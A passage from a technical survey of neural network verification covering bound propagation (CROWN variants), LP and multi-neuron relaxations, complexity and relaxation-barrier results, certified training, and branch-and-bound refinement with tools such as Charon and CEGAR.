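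The solver can also adjust the slopes. If both neurons have the same α, the lower lines cancel and give y ≥ 0. Wang and colleagues describe a version of CROWN, sometimes called α-CROWN, that improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the solver can stop the ascent at any time and still have a valid bound.

The work is still polynomial, but greater than for intervals. To obtain l and u for one layer, CROWN traces the lines back through all earlier layers, multiplying two n × n matrices at each one. Zhang and colleagues calculate the total work as O(m²n³), so doubling the number of layers quadruples the work and doubling their width multiplies it by eight. Their program took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

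### The linear program over all triangles

Propagation uses only one of the triangle's two lower sides at each neuron, or a line between them. A linear program can use both sides. It finds the lowest or highest output that satisfies all the layers' equations, all the triangles' inequalities and the limits of the input region together. For the absolute-value network with x between −1 and 2, it finds the correct minimum of 0 without anyone having to choose a slope.

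Propagation would no longer be fast if it kept both parts of a two-part lower limit at each neuron. Huchette and colleagues point out that the number of constraints to propagate would then grow exponentially.

Ehlers also used the linear program to tighten its triangles. His method starts with limits from interval arithmetic, then minimises and maximises the value of each neuron in turn. The new limits give smaller triangles, and the process can repeat. He included the violation among the constraints, so the limits need to hold only for inputs that could violate the property. If the constraints have no common solution, the answer is UNSAT.

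This requires two linear programs per neuron in each round, and large networks have millions of neurons. Ehlers notes that solvers often use the simplex algorithm instead of polynomial-time methods because it tends to be faster in practice, even though its worst case is exponential. Graphics processors don't speed up such solvers much, but Wang and colleagues report that CROWN runs well on these processors and can be a few orders of magnitude faster.

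The table compares the methods on the examples so far. In the last two columns, the methods that need limits on the input of z4 all use −2 and 4.

| Method | Main work for m layers of n neurons | Highest y, absolute value, x from −1 to 1 | Lowest y, absolute value, x from −1 to 2 | Lowest y, four-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | about m·n² operations | 2 | 0 | −20 |
| Lines, with CROWN's choice of slope | about m²·n³ operations | 1 | −1 | about −17.3 |
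| Linear program over all triangles | one large program, or two per neuron for tighter limits | 1 | 0 | about −17.3 |
| True value | exponential in the worst case | 1 | 0 | −16 |

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such linear programs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, to learn how much the linear program gains on realistic networks. They measured the largest change per pixel that each method could certify as harmless. The linear program certified only slightly more than a method that uses the same triangles but needs less computation. The smallest harmful changes that PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the linear program could certify. A partial solver that combined PGD with the linear program would return UNKNOWN for every size in between.

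Propagation can give tighter results than the linear program, which usually takes the limits on the neurons' inputs as fixed. Wang and colleagues' propagation method, β-CROWN, can do this because it also optimises the slopes used to compute those limits. The triangles still restrict what either approach can prove.

### Relaxations over several inputs or neurons

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of looseness. "Geometric loss" arises when the solver replaces the set of values that a layer's neurons can receive together with a larger, simpler set. "Functional loss" arises when the linear functions chosen over that set are looser than necessary. In the absolute-value network, the two neurons receive x and −x, so the possible pairs form one diagonal of a square. Setting separate limits for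 each neuron causes geometric loss because it admits the whole square.

Chiu and colleagues show that α-CROWN has no functional loss at a layer once the solver has accepted such a box, so better slopes can't undo the loss from the box. That loss is especially large when the input region is a ball, which limits the Euclidean distance from the original image instead of the change in each pixel. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for an MNIST image of 784 pixels.

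Their method keeps the shape that each layer's weights produce from the previous layer's approximation. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it increased the share of images verified for such regions by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

A triangle also loses information about a neuron's separate inputs. In the four-neuron network, the triangle for z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) depends only on the sum x1 + x2. At the corner (1, −1), the sum is 0 and so is the real value of z1, but the triangle's upper line allows z1 to be 1. This error produces the spurious −17.3. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation of a single neuron that uses its inputs individually. It includes the inequality z1 ≤ x2 + 1, which forces z1 to be 0 at that corner. With the corresponding inequalities for z2, the lower limit on y becomes exactly −16.

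The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron. But Huchette and colleagues report that a solver can check, in time proportional to the number of inputs, whether a given point violates any of them. The solver can therefore add only the inequalities it needs.

For a neuron with a single input, the triangle already contains everything this approach could add. The dependence between neurons can still be missing. Consider

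y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½),

again with x from −1 to 1. The output never exceeds ½, but the triangles allow ¾ at x = ½. There, the upper line of the first neuron gives ¾ while the second neuron may be 0. Each value is possible according to that neuron's own triangle, and only a constraint on both neurons can exclude the combination.

The solver can add the inequality ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) ≤ ½ to its relaxation, which then gives the correct maximum. The inequality follows from the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. If both neurons are inactive, the difference is 0. If only the first is active, the difference is x, which is at most ½. If both are active, the difference is exactly ½. The second can't be active alone.

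#### Selecting only a few neurons

Considering all combinations is practical for two neurons but not for a whole layer. Even if a solver considers only small groups, a large network contains many of them. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore generate joint constraints for a few selected neurons and use ordinary lines for the rest. Their method repeats four steps:

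1. DeepPoly computes initial limits for all neurons. If these already contradict the violation, the answer is UNSAT.
2. A score estimates how much the limits on the output depend on whether each unstable neuron is active or inactive. The method selects the two or three highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.
3. The method creates constraints on sums and differences of the selected neurons, after subtracting a multiple of each neuron's input. For each constraint, it computes a bound in every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the loosest, as in the example above.
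4. Linear programs use the new constraints to tighten the limits throughout the network.

The method keeps groups small because the number of sign patterns grows exponentially with group size. A constraint can add, subtract or omit each neuron, so a group of d neurons has 3^d − 2d − 1 patterns that involve at least two neurons. This gives 4 patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method applies each pattern to both the upper and the lower lines.

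Shmuel and Katz illustrate the effect with a small network whose output should never be negative. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, which leaves the query undecided. Eight joint constraints on two neurons raise the bound to 0.1, which proves the property. Constraining all the unstable neurons gives the same bound but requires twelve constraints.

The experiments tested the method in Marabou, an exact solver that builds on Reluplex, on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks. The three versions differed only in how they first computed bounds, and each then ran Marabou's usual search. Each query had a time limit of 235 minutes.

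| First computation of limits | Queries decided, out of 344 | Average time per decided query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly alone | 202 | 751 seconds |
| with joint constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
| with joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

The selective version decided 49% more queries than DeepPoly alone. The averages are harder to compare because each covers a different set of queries. The gain varied widely between networks. On one with eight layers of 100 neurons, the number of decided queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100, while on another both versions decided 18 out of 36. For many easy queries, the additional constraints only made the solver slower. On one network with multiplication and softmax operations, the solver did best with constraints for nearly all neurons, deciding all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the selective version.

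The tests show an improvement over Marabou's standard setting, but they don't establish one over the strongest alternatives. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with β-CROWN and two established multi-neuron methods, PRIMA and k-ReLU, to future work. The queries also had limited variety, since 144 of the 344 concerned the same test image.

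## Why a fast solver must sometimes answer "unknown"

Tighter relaxations and better searches for counterexamples both make UNKNOWN answers rarer. Unless P = NP, however, no polynomial-time method can eliminate them without sometimes giving a wrong answer. The argument is short:

1. For ReLU networks, deciding the query exactly is NP-complete.
2. Suppose a solver always finishes in polynomial time, gives only correct SAT and UNSAT answers, and never returns UNKNOWN.
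3. This solver would decide an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.
4. If P ≠ NP, every correct polynomial-time solver therefore returns UNKNOWN on some queries.

The argument needs only the hardness half of NP-completeness, which Sälzer and Lange prove by translating 3-SAT into networks.

A fast and correct solver can't restrict its UNKNOWN answers to one kind of query. If it returned UNKNOWN only when the correct answer was SAT, a user could read every UNKNOWN as SAT and would have a fast exact solver. The same reasoning applies with SAT and UNSAT exchanged. Every fast and correct solver therefore fails to prove some true properties and misses some real counterexamples. Both failures must occur on infinitely many queries, because a programmer could fix any finite number of them by storing the correct answers in a table.

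Running several fast solvers in turn has the same limitation, because combining a fixed number of polynomial-time solvers gives another polynomial-time solver. Whether a query gets UNKNOWN also depends on the solver, since for any given query, some fast solver could have the answer stored in a table.

### Worst cases and noisy networks

The argument doesn't establish how often UNKNOWN occurs. It relies on networks that encode logical formulas, and a solver could fail on many of those while deciding nearly every query about an ordinary image classifier.

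The encoded networks also look fragile because their weights fit together exactly, so a little random noise might remove whatever makes them hard to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines this possibility with smoothed analysis, a method that helped explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice. An adversary chooses a network, Gaussian noise shifts every weight and bias, and the verifier only has to be fast on average over the noise.

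The proof translates a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU neurons per clause. When all inputs are 0 or 1, each true clause adds 1/3 to the output and each false clause adds nothing. Rounding an intermediate input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The highest output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

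Soltanalian then uses the known result that it is already NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment fully satisfies from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The highest output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for the other kind. With the threshold halfway between these values, noise can change the answer only if it moves the output by at least m/60. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) and m is at least 64, the probability of a changed answer is at most e^(−m/8).

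So no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of every network, unless NP ⊆ BPP. Most theorists doubt that NP ⊆ BPP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small probability of error.

The same proof also applies to partial solvers. Soltanalian stops the verifier after a time limit and counts a timeout as a failure, and an UNKNOWN answer can be counted the same way. The proof still works if the solver returns UNKNOWN in a tenth of cases. Under the same assumption, every correct polynomial-time solver therefore has some networks for which it returns UNKNOWN on at least a tenth of the noisy versions.

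An adversary still chooses the original network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. But the result shows that hardness does not always depend on an exact coincidence among the weights.

### Networks with few inputs or few layers

Some restrictions make an exact answer possible in polynomial time, such as a fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons, as Sälzer and Lange showed. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) examine networks that have few inputs or few layers but whose layers may be wide.

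A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear formula within each one. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the plane along a line. A hundred lines create at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations of active and inactive neurons. With d inputs, a layer of n neurons creates at most on the order of n^d regions, and each later layer can divide every region again. An exact solver can list all the regions and solve linear programs for each. For h hidden layers, this takes n^(h·d) steps, times a polynomial in the query size.

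If d and h are fixed, this method runs in polynomial time, so a solver for such networks never needs to return UNKNOWN. But the exponent makes the method impractical for most networks. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51.

Froese and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of hidden layers, the exponent of n in the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, d. This rules out running times such as 2^d·n³ and means that listing the regions is essentially optimal. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables.

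For one hidden layer, the proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph, in which each node has one of k colours, contains k nodes of different colours that all have edges to one another. Each node gets its own number, chosen so that every pair of nodes has a different sum. The network has one input per colour. An input adds one point to the output if it equals the number of a node of its colour, and two inputs add another point if their sum equals the sum of the numbers at the two ends of an edge. With three colours, the highest output is 6 if the required group exists and at most 5 if it doesn't. A sufficiently fast verifier for networks with few inputs would therefore detect such groups faster than the hypothesis allows.

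Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can have any depth, because the early layers can extract the digits of that input and each digit can act as a separate choice.

| Restriction on the network | Is an exact answer possible in polynomial time? |
|---|---|
| fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons | yes |
| fixed limits on both inputs and layers | yes, but the exponent grows with inputs times hidden layers |
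| one hidden layer, any number of inputs | no, unless P = NP |
| one input, any number of layers | no, unless P = NP |

### Approximate answers are hard too

Users often want to know how large a change the network can tolerate. Let r0 be the size of the smallest change that causes a violation. A fast method might certify a smaller radius r, guaranteeing that no change of size up to r causes a violation. If r0/r were always close to 1, then, at least for properties that hold, the method would answer UNKNOWN only in a narrow range of radii just below r0.

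*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that no fast method can guarantee this when the size of a change is its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the true radius of every ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, which suggests that any fast method may certify only about a ninth of the true radius for some networks. The theorem is asymptotic, so this number indicates only the scale.

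The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. Each set corresponds to an input that starts at 0, and raising the input close to 1 selects the set. The output becomes positive only when the selected sets cover all the elements. The smallest total change therefore gives the size of the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate within the same logarithmic factor.

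In this proof, n is the number of elements. The construction also takes maxima and minima, which each require several ReLU neurons, so counting every neuron would change the constant in front of the logarithm but not the logarithmic growth. The theorem doesn't cover the more common robustness question, which limits the change to each pixel separately.

In experiments on small networks, Weng and colleagues' fast methods did much better than the worst case. They certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values from Reluplex and ran more than 10,000 times faster.

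Estimating the highest output is even harder in the worst case. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating it within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. If a network's maximum is either zero or positive, an estimate within any factor, even a million, shows which it is.

### Relaxations that more time cannot make exact

The results so far limit what a solver can do in a given time, and all of them rest on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Some relaxations also have a limit that doesn't depend on such assumptions. Even with unlimited time, solving them would not give the exact answer.

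Salman and colleagues describe this barrier for methods that relax each layer separately and keep the limits on the neurons' inputs fixed. For ReLU, the best such relaxation uses the triangles from the previous section. Lagrangian dual methods allow violations of the network's equations but add a penalty for each one, then look for the penalties that give the best limit on the output. One version starts from the exact network instead of a relaxation, so it might be expected to give a tighter limit than the triangles do.

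Salman and colleagues prove that its best limit is the same as the triangles'. Their result also covers other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate windows, each with its own best convex relaxation. It doesn't cover semidefinite programming (a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation), solvers that combine a relaxation with exact search, or the tighter single-neuron constraints in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*.

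#### Rewriting the network

Different networks can compute the same function, so one might look for a version that the triangles handle exactly. This fails even for the larger of two numbers. One way to compute it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y range from 0 to 1, the triangle's upper line bounds the output above by (x + y + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), the triangles cannot precisely bound any finite ReLU network that computes this function.

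The result applies to a network that must work for every input box. For a single known box, an extra neuron could cap the output at 1 and make the limits exact. But on the smaller box from 0 to 0.5, the same network would still get an upper limit of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Functions of one input are easier. Interval arithmetic can be exact for monotone piecewise linear functions if the network is written in a suitable form. The triangle relaxation can also be exact for convex ones, and relaxations over several neurons can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input.

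#### Considering whole layers together

Relaxations over several neurons are stronger than triangles, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that they have a barrier of their own. They consider the tightest convex relaxation of each layer, which takes all its neurons into account at once. Their example has two inputs from −1 to 1 and begins with

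u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The next layer computes y = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, using two ReLU neurons for each absolute value. The input (−1, −1) gives u1 = 2 and u2 = 0, while (−1, 1) gives u1 = 0 and u2 = 2. A convex set that contains both results must also contain their midpoint, u1 = u2 = 1, where y would be 0. No input produces this midpoint, because u1 + u2 is at most 1 whenever both neurons are active. The true minimum of y is 1.

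A solver that uses this relaxation can't prove that y stays above 0.5. Adding constraints on the first layer doesn't help, because every convex relaxation of that layer must include the midpoint. The error can also be arbitrarily large, since multiplying the output by 100 increases the gap from 1 to 100. Mao and colleagues prove that for every convex polytope of inputs and every finite error, some network makes the relaxation at least that inaccurate. They extend the incompleteness result to relaxations that consider any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and to sigmoid and tanh networks.

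A relaxation of the entire network at once could be exact, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that finding the tightest one is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

Mao and colleagues describe two ways around their barrier. One is to add a polynomial number of ReLU neurons that don't change the network's function but let the layer-by-layer relaxation become exact. This doesn't contradict the NP-completeness argument, because computing the tightest relaxation of a whole layer may take exponential time. The triangle relaxation can't be made exact this way, no matter how many neurons are added.

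The other way is to divide the input region. In the example, cutting the square at x2 = 0 excludes the midpoint from the relaxation of each half. The lower bound on y rises from 0 to 2/3 in both halves, which proves that y stays above 0.5. Mao and colleagues also show that relaxations over several neurons need fewer pieces than triangle relaxations do to give exact answers.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

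The worst-case results apply to solvers that must accept any network. Developers can choose which network to train, so they can avoid some that are hard to verify. In certified training, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small region around each training example. It then adjusts the weights so that these bounds, and not just the output for the example itself, favor the correct label.

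Such training can tighten the relaxation by moving neurons' input ranges away from zero. If a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, its triangle has an area of 0.5. Shifting the range to −0.1 to 1.9 reduces the area to 0.095, and shifting it by another 0.1 makes the neuron stable, so it needs no triangle.

Salman and colleagues note that the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues is fast on networks trained with a relaxation in this way, but much slower on normally trained ones. They also mention a method by Xiao and colleagues that trains networks to make exact verification faster, but reduces their performance somewhat. Accuracy may fall because a stable neuron acts as a linear function over the whole region. The more neurons are stable, the less the network can vary its response to nearby inputs, including those that belong to different classes.

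Robust training doesn't remove the need for UNKNOWN. Salman and colleagues also measured a gap between certified and harmful changes on robustly trained networks. Training helps most with the kind of region and property it targeted, and it doesn't help an auditor who has to verify a finished network.

Developers can also restrict the architecture. If all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, the output is a convex function of the input, and lowering any neuron's value never raises the output. The linear program over the triangles therefore finds the exact minimum, so a fast solver can decide every query about whether the output falls to a given threshold.

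The maximum output is hard to compute even for these networks. Soltanalian gives the example of a network that takes one input between 0 and 1 for each node of a graph and adds up |xi − xj| over all the edges. Its highest output is the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split in two, which is NP-hard to compute. The restriction is also awkward for classifiers, because robustness depends on the difference between two scores, and the difference between two convex functions need not be convex.

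## How refinement turns "unknown" into a definite answer

When Mao and colleagues cut their square of inputs in half, a relaxation could prove on each half what it could not prove on the whole. A verifier can make such cuts systematically. It gives the whole query to a partial solver and, whenever the answer is UNKNOWN, replaces the query with smaller ones. This is the most common kind of refinement, and the loop is short:

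```
cases := { the original query }
while cases is not empty:
    take one case q out of cases
    ask the partial solver about q
    if the answer is SAT:      return SAT
    if the answer is UNSAT:    drop q
    if the answer is UNKNOWN:  split q and add the parts to cases
return UNSAT
```

The loop never returns UNKNOWN. If it stops, it has either found a violation or dropped every case.

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) recognised this loop as a form of branch and bound, a general method for finding the minimum of a function. The method keeps track of the lowest value found so far, computes a lower limit on the function in each region, and drops every region whose limit is above that value. It stops when the lowest value and the lowest limit differ by less than a small ε. Verification only requires finding out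 whether a violation exists. Bunel and colleagues add layers to the network so that a negative output means a violation. The verifier can then use 0 as the threshold from the start, dropping any region whose lower limit is above 0 and stopping at the first input with a negative output.

Two older solvers, Reluplex and Planet, are versions of the same loop, and both split on neurons. Ehlers built Planet on his triangle relaxation. Reluplex uses a looser relaxation, which replaces the triangle's sloping upper side with the flat limit a ≤ u. For the absolute-value network with x from −1 to 1, this allows y = 2, so Reluplex's relaxation cannot prove that y is at most 1.5, while Planet's triangles can. However, Planet does not search for counterexamples early, and it returns SAT only after it has fixed every neuron as active or inactive.

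### Three checks instead of one

Interval arithmetic left the same property, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) at most 1.5, undecided. With a cut at x = 0, the loop settles it:

| Range of x | Highest first neuron | Highest second neuron | Upper limit on y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | UNKNOWN |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | UNSAT |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | UNSAT |

The solver treats the two neurons as independent in the second and third checks, just as it did in the first. But on each half one of them is always 0, so this mistake no longer affects the result. This depends on where the cut is made. A cut at 0.6 would leave a limit of 1.6 on the left piece, and the loop would have to split again.

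Splitting also helps find counterexamples. For the property that y is at most 0.9, a solver that tries only midpoints finds no counterexample at x = 0. If the loop keeps halving the interval and always takes the right half, the next midpoints are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. The last of these gives y = 0.9375, so the fifth check returns SAT.

### When the whole procedure is complete

A leaf is a case that the search cannot split any further. The whole procedure is complete, even though its individual checks are not, under three conditions:

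- Covering: the parts of a case together contain all of its inputs and no others.
- Finite paths: no sequence of splits, each applied to a part of the previous case, goes on forever.
- Decided leaves: the partial solver never returns UNKNOWN on a leaf.

The proof is by induction. The cases form a tree, with the original query at the top and the parts of each case below it. Every split creates finitely many parts, so if every path is finite, the whole tree is finite (König's lemma). Each case therefore has a longest path below it, of some length n.

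If n = 0, the loop does not split the case. This happens only when the solver answers SAT or UNSAT, which it always does on a leaf. A partial solver's SAT and UNSAT answers are always correct, so the result is correct.

Now suppose that the loop gives correct answers for all cases whose longest path has length n or less, and take a case whose longest path has length n + 1. The solver returned UNKNOWN, and the loop split the case into parts to which the assumption applies. If the case contains a violating input, at least one part contains it because the parts cover the case, and the loop returns SAT. If the case contains no violating input, neither does any part, and the loop drops them all. The loop is correct in both situations, so by induction its result is correct for the original query.

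If covering fails, the search may miss a violation and wrongly return UNSAT. If either of the other two conditions fails, the search may never finish or may reach a case it can neither decide nor split, but any answer it returns is still correct.

Bunel and colleagues also require that the parts do not overlap. The proof holds without this requirement, because overlap only causes repeated work.

If each split creates two parts and no path has more than k splits, the loop makes at most 2^(k+1) − 1 checks. Completeness can require exponentially many checks, even if each one runs in polynomial time, as the hardness results lead us to expect.

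### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

An input split cuts the region along one coordinate. A neuron split requires one unstable neuron to be active in one part and inactive in the other. In the absolute-value network, the cut at x = 0 is both kinds of split, because x is also the input of the first neuron. Some searches split on other conditions, such as whether a graph contains a particular edge.

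Input splits suit networks with few inputs. For an MNIST image, halving the range of each of the 784 pixels once produces 2^784 pieces, about 10^236. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses only neuron splits for this reason.

Splitting on neurons also guarantees finite paths, because with k unstable neurons no path can have more than k splits. Many paths are shorter. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how the new limits on a case may show that more neurons are now stable, or that the chosen combination is impossible.

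Each kind of split can break one of the conditions for completeness.

#### Halving that never ends

Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where two separate neurons compute the same value, and let x range from 0 to 1. Then y is always 0, so the property y ≤ 0 holds.

On a piece that runs from a to a + w, each neuron's output lies between a and a + w. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, so its upper limit on y is (a + w) − a = w. Halving the piece halves this limit but never brings it to 0, so every piece gets the answer UNKNOWN and the loop runs forever.

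Adding a tolerance makes the search end. If the verifier accepts any upper limit of 0.01 or less, it stops when w reaches 1/128, about 0.0078. By then it has 128 pieces and has made 255 checks (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128). It has proved that y is at most 0.01, which is weaker than the original property.

The trouble is that the true maximum equals the threshold. If the property were "y is at most 0.01", the same 255 checks would prove it without any tolerance. In general, if the error of the limits shrinks in proportion to the width of the piece, halving eventually proves every property that holds with some margin. Better bounds also help, since tracing lines back to the input, as CROWN does, gives x − x = 0 in a single check. Splitting neurons doesn't help here, because both neurons are stable when x is never negative.

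If the loop always continues with the newest case, it may stay on an endless path and miss a counterexample in another piece. Taking the oldest case first avoids this.

#### A leaf that contains no inputs

For the other failure, let

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5),

with x from −1 to 1, and let the property be that y is at most 0.6. The output reaches 0.5 at both ends of the range and never exceeds it, so the property holds. A solver with plain intervals and neuron splits proceeds as follows:

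| First neuron | Second neuron | Upper limit on y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| not fixed | not fixed | 1.0 | UNKNOWN |
| inactive | not fixed | 0.5 | UNSAT |
| active | not fixed | 1.0 | UNKNOWN |
| active | inactive | 0.5 | UNSAT |
| active | active | 1.0 | UNKNOWN |

The last case is a leaf because no neuron remains to split, so the search is stuck. But no input belongs to this case, since the first neuron is active only if x ≥ 0.5 and the second only if x ≤ −0.5. Interval analysis misses this contradiction because it bounds each neuron separately and never applies the condition x ≥ 0.5 to the input. If a verifier assumed that the bound of 1.0 is a real output because every neuron is now linear, it would return a false SAT.

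A linear program detects the contradiction between x ≥ 0.5 and −x ≥ 0.5. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 1, so no x satisfies both and the answer is UNSAT. The program could have finished earlier, since x ≥ 0.5 alone makes the second neuron inactive and limits y to 0.5. A solver can also record that these two neurons are never active together and skip that combination if it comes up again.

Substituting the active formulas for both neurons also settles this leaf, because it gives y = −1, but this depends on the weights. If the network subtracted the second neuron from the first instead of adding them, the same substitution would give 2x, which reaches 2, even though that network's output never exceeds 0.5.

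*Fast and Complete* (2020) pointed out that earlier work had usually taken completeness for granted, and that the bounding method must also check whether a case is possible. Splitting neurons can also help little higher up in the tree because, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, bound propagation treats neurons independently and does not carry a split's conditions any further. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN builds these conditions into the propagation.

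### Charon and almost-counterexamples

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give up a little completeness in exchange for a guarantee that input splitting stops. Their tool, Charon, checks whether a classifier gives one label to a whole region. Call the score of that label minus the highest other score the margin. A margin of 0 or less is a violation. For each region, Charon takes these steps:

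1. It searches for the input with the smallest margin by projected gradient descent. If the margin found is 0 or less, it returns that input as a counterexample.
2. Otherwise it tries to prove the property with a relaxation, using either intervals or zonotopes (polytopes that are symmetric about their centre).
3. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two along one coordinate and repeats the procedure on both parts.

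In one example, a small network computes the exclusive-or function, and both inputs range from 0.3 to 0.7. Analysis with zonotopes cannot prove the property being checked on the whole square of inputs. Charon splits the square at x1 = 0.5 and proves the property on the left half, then splits the right half at x2 = 0.42 and proves it on both remaining pieces.

The procedure described so far may never stop, because a gradient search can miss a violation no matter how small the region becomes. Anderson and colleagues note that a search that always found the smallest margin would fix this, but that search would also decide the original query by itself.

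Refinement can continue forever without reaching a definite answer. Suppose a network computes y = |x − 1/3| for x from 0 to 1, and the property is violated when y is 0 or less. Only x = 1/3 violates it. A search that repeatedly halves the range and tests midpoints tests only fractions whose denominators are powers of two, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. It never tests 1/3, and it can't prove the property on the piece that contains 1/3 because the property is false there.

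Charon therefore stops as soon as it finds an input whose margin is at most δ, for some small positive δ. Anderson and colleagues call such an input a δ-counterexample. With δ = 0.01, the midpoint search above would stop at its sixth approximation of 1/3, x ≈ 0.328, where y is about 0.005.

This version of Charon provably terminates under two assumptions. Every cut must produce two parts whose diameters are at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the original piece's diameter. The diameter of the relaxation's output set must also be at most a constant times the diameter of the input region. After enough cuts, the possible outputs for a piece are so close together that their margins differ by less than δ, and Charon does not split that piece again. If the search finds a margin above δ, every output in the relaxation has a positive margin and the proof succeeds. If it finds a margin of δ or less,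 Charon returns the input with that margin.

The first assumption requires more than Anderson and colleagues suggest. They write that a cut away from the region's boundary is enough, but repeated cuts across the short side of a long, thin box never bring its diameter below the length of the long side. Halving the longest side works because, in a box with n dimensions, each such cut multiplies the diameter by at most √(1 − 3/(4n)). This factor is about 0.79 for two inputs and about 0.9995 for 784, so refinement may need very many cuts to reach its guaranteed end.

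Charon is therefore δ-complete, meaning that it either proves robustness or returns a δ-counterexample. δ weakens Charon's reports of violations but does not affect its proofs. Running the network on the returned input shows whether the margin is 0 or less. If it isn't, the original query is still undecided, but the user knows where the network comes close to a violation.

Unlike Charon's rule, the tolerance of 0.01 in the halving example weakens the proof. Charon's rule would have stopped that search immediately, because the output equals the threshold everywhere, which makes every input a δ-counterexample even though the property holds.

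Charon uses a policy learned from earlier runs to choose where to split the input region and which relaxation to use. Anderson and colleagues trained this policy on only 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network. A bad policy can slow Charon down but cannot cause a wrong proof. On their image-classifier benchmarks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, an interval-based tool, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

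### Refining the network instead of the region

A verifier can also simplify the network instead of splitting the region. It first checks a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network never exceeds the threshold, neither does the original. If it does, the solver returns an input where this happens, and the verifier runs the original network on that input. If the original also exceeds the threshold, the violation is real and the query is answered. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier uses it to decide which part of the simplification to undo. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) adapted this method, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), to neural networks from the verification of other systems.

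The simplification merges neurons in the same layer. To make merging safe, it first rewrites the network so that increasing any hidden neuron's value can push the output in only one direction, and so that each neuron's outgoing weights all have the same sign. This can make the network up to four times as large. It then merges pairs of neurons of the same type. For neurons that raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of the two weights on each outgoing one. If the incoming values are never negative, as when they come from other ReLUs, merging can raise the output but never lower it.

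An adaptation of their example has three neurons and two inputs, each from 0 to 1:

v1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), v2 = ReLU(4·x1 − x2), v3 = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2).

Suppose y = 4·v1 + 4·v2 + 4·v3 and the property is y ≤ 40. Merging all three neurons gives 12·ReLU(4·x1 − x2), which is 48 at the input (1, 0). The original network gives 28 there, so the counterexample is spurious.

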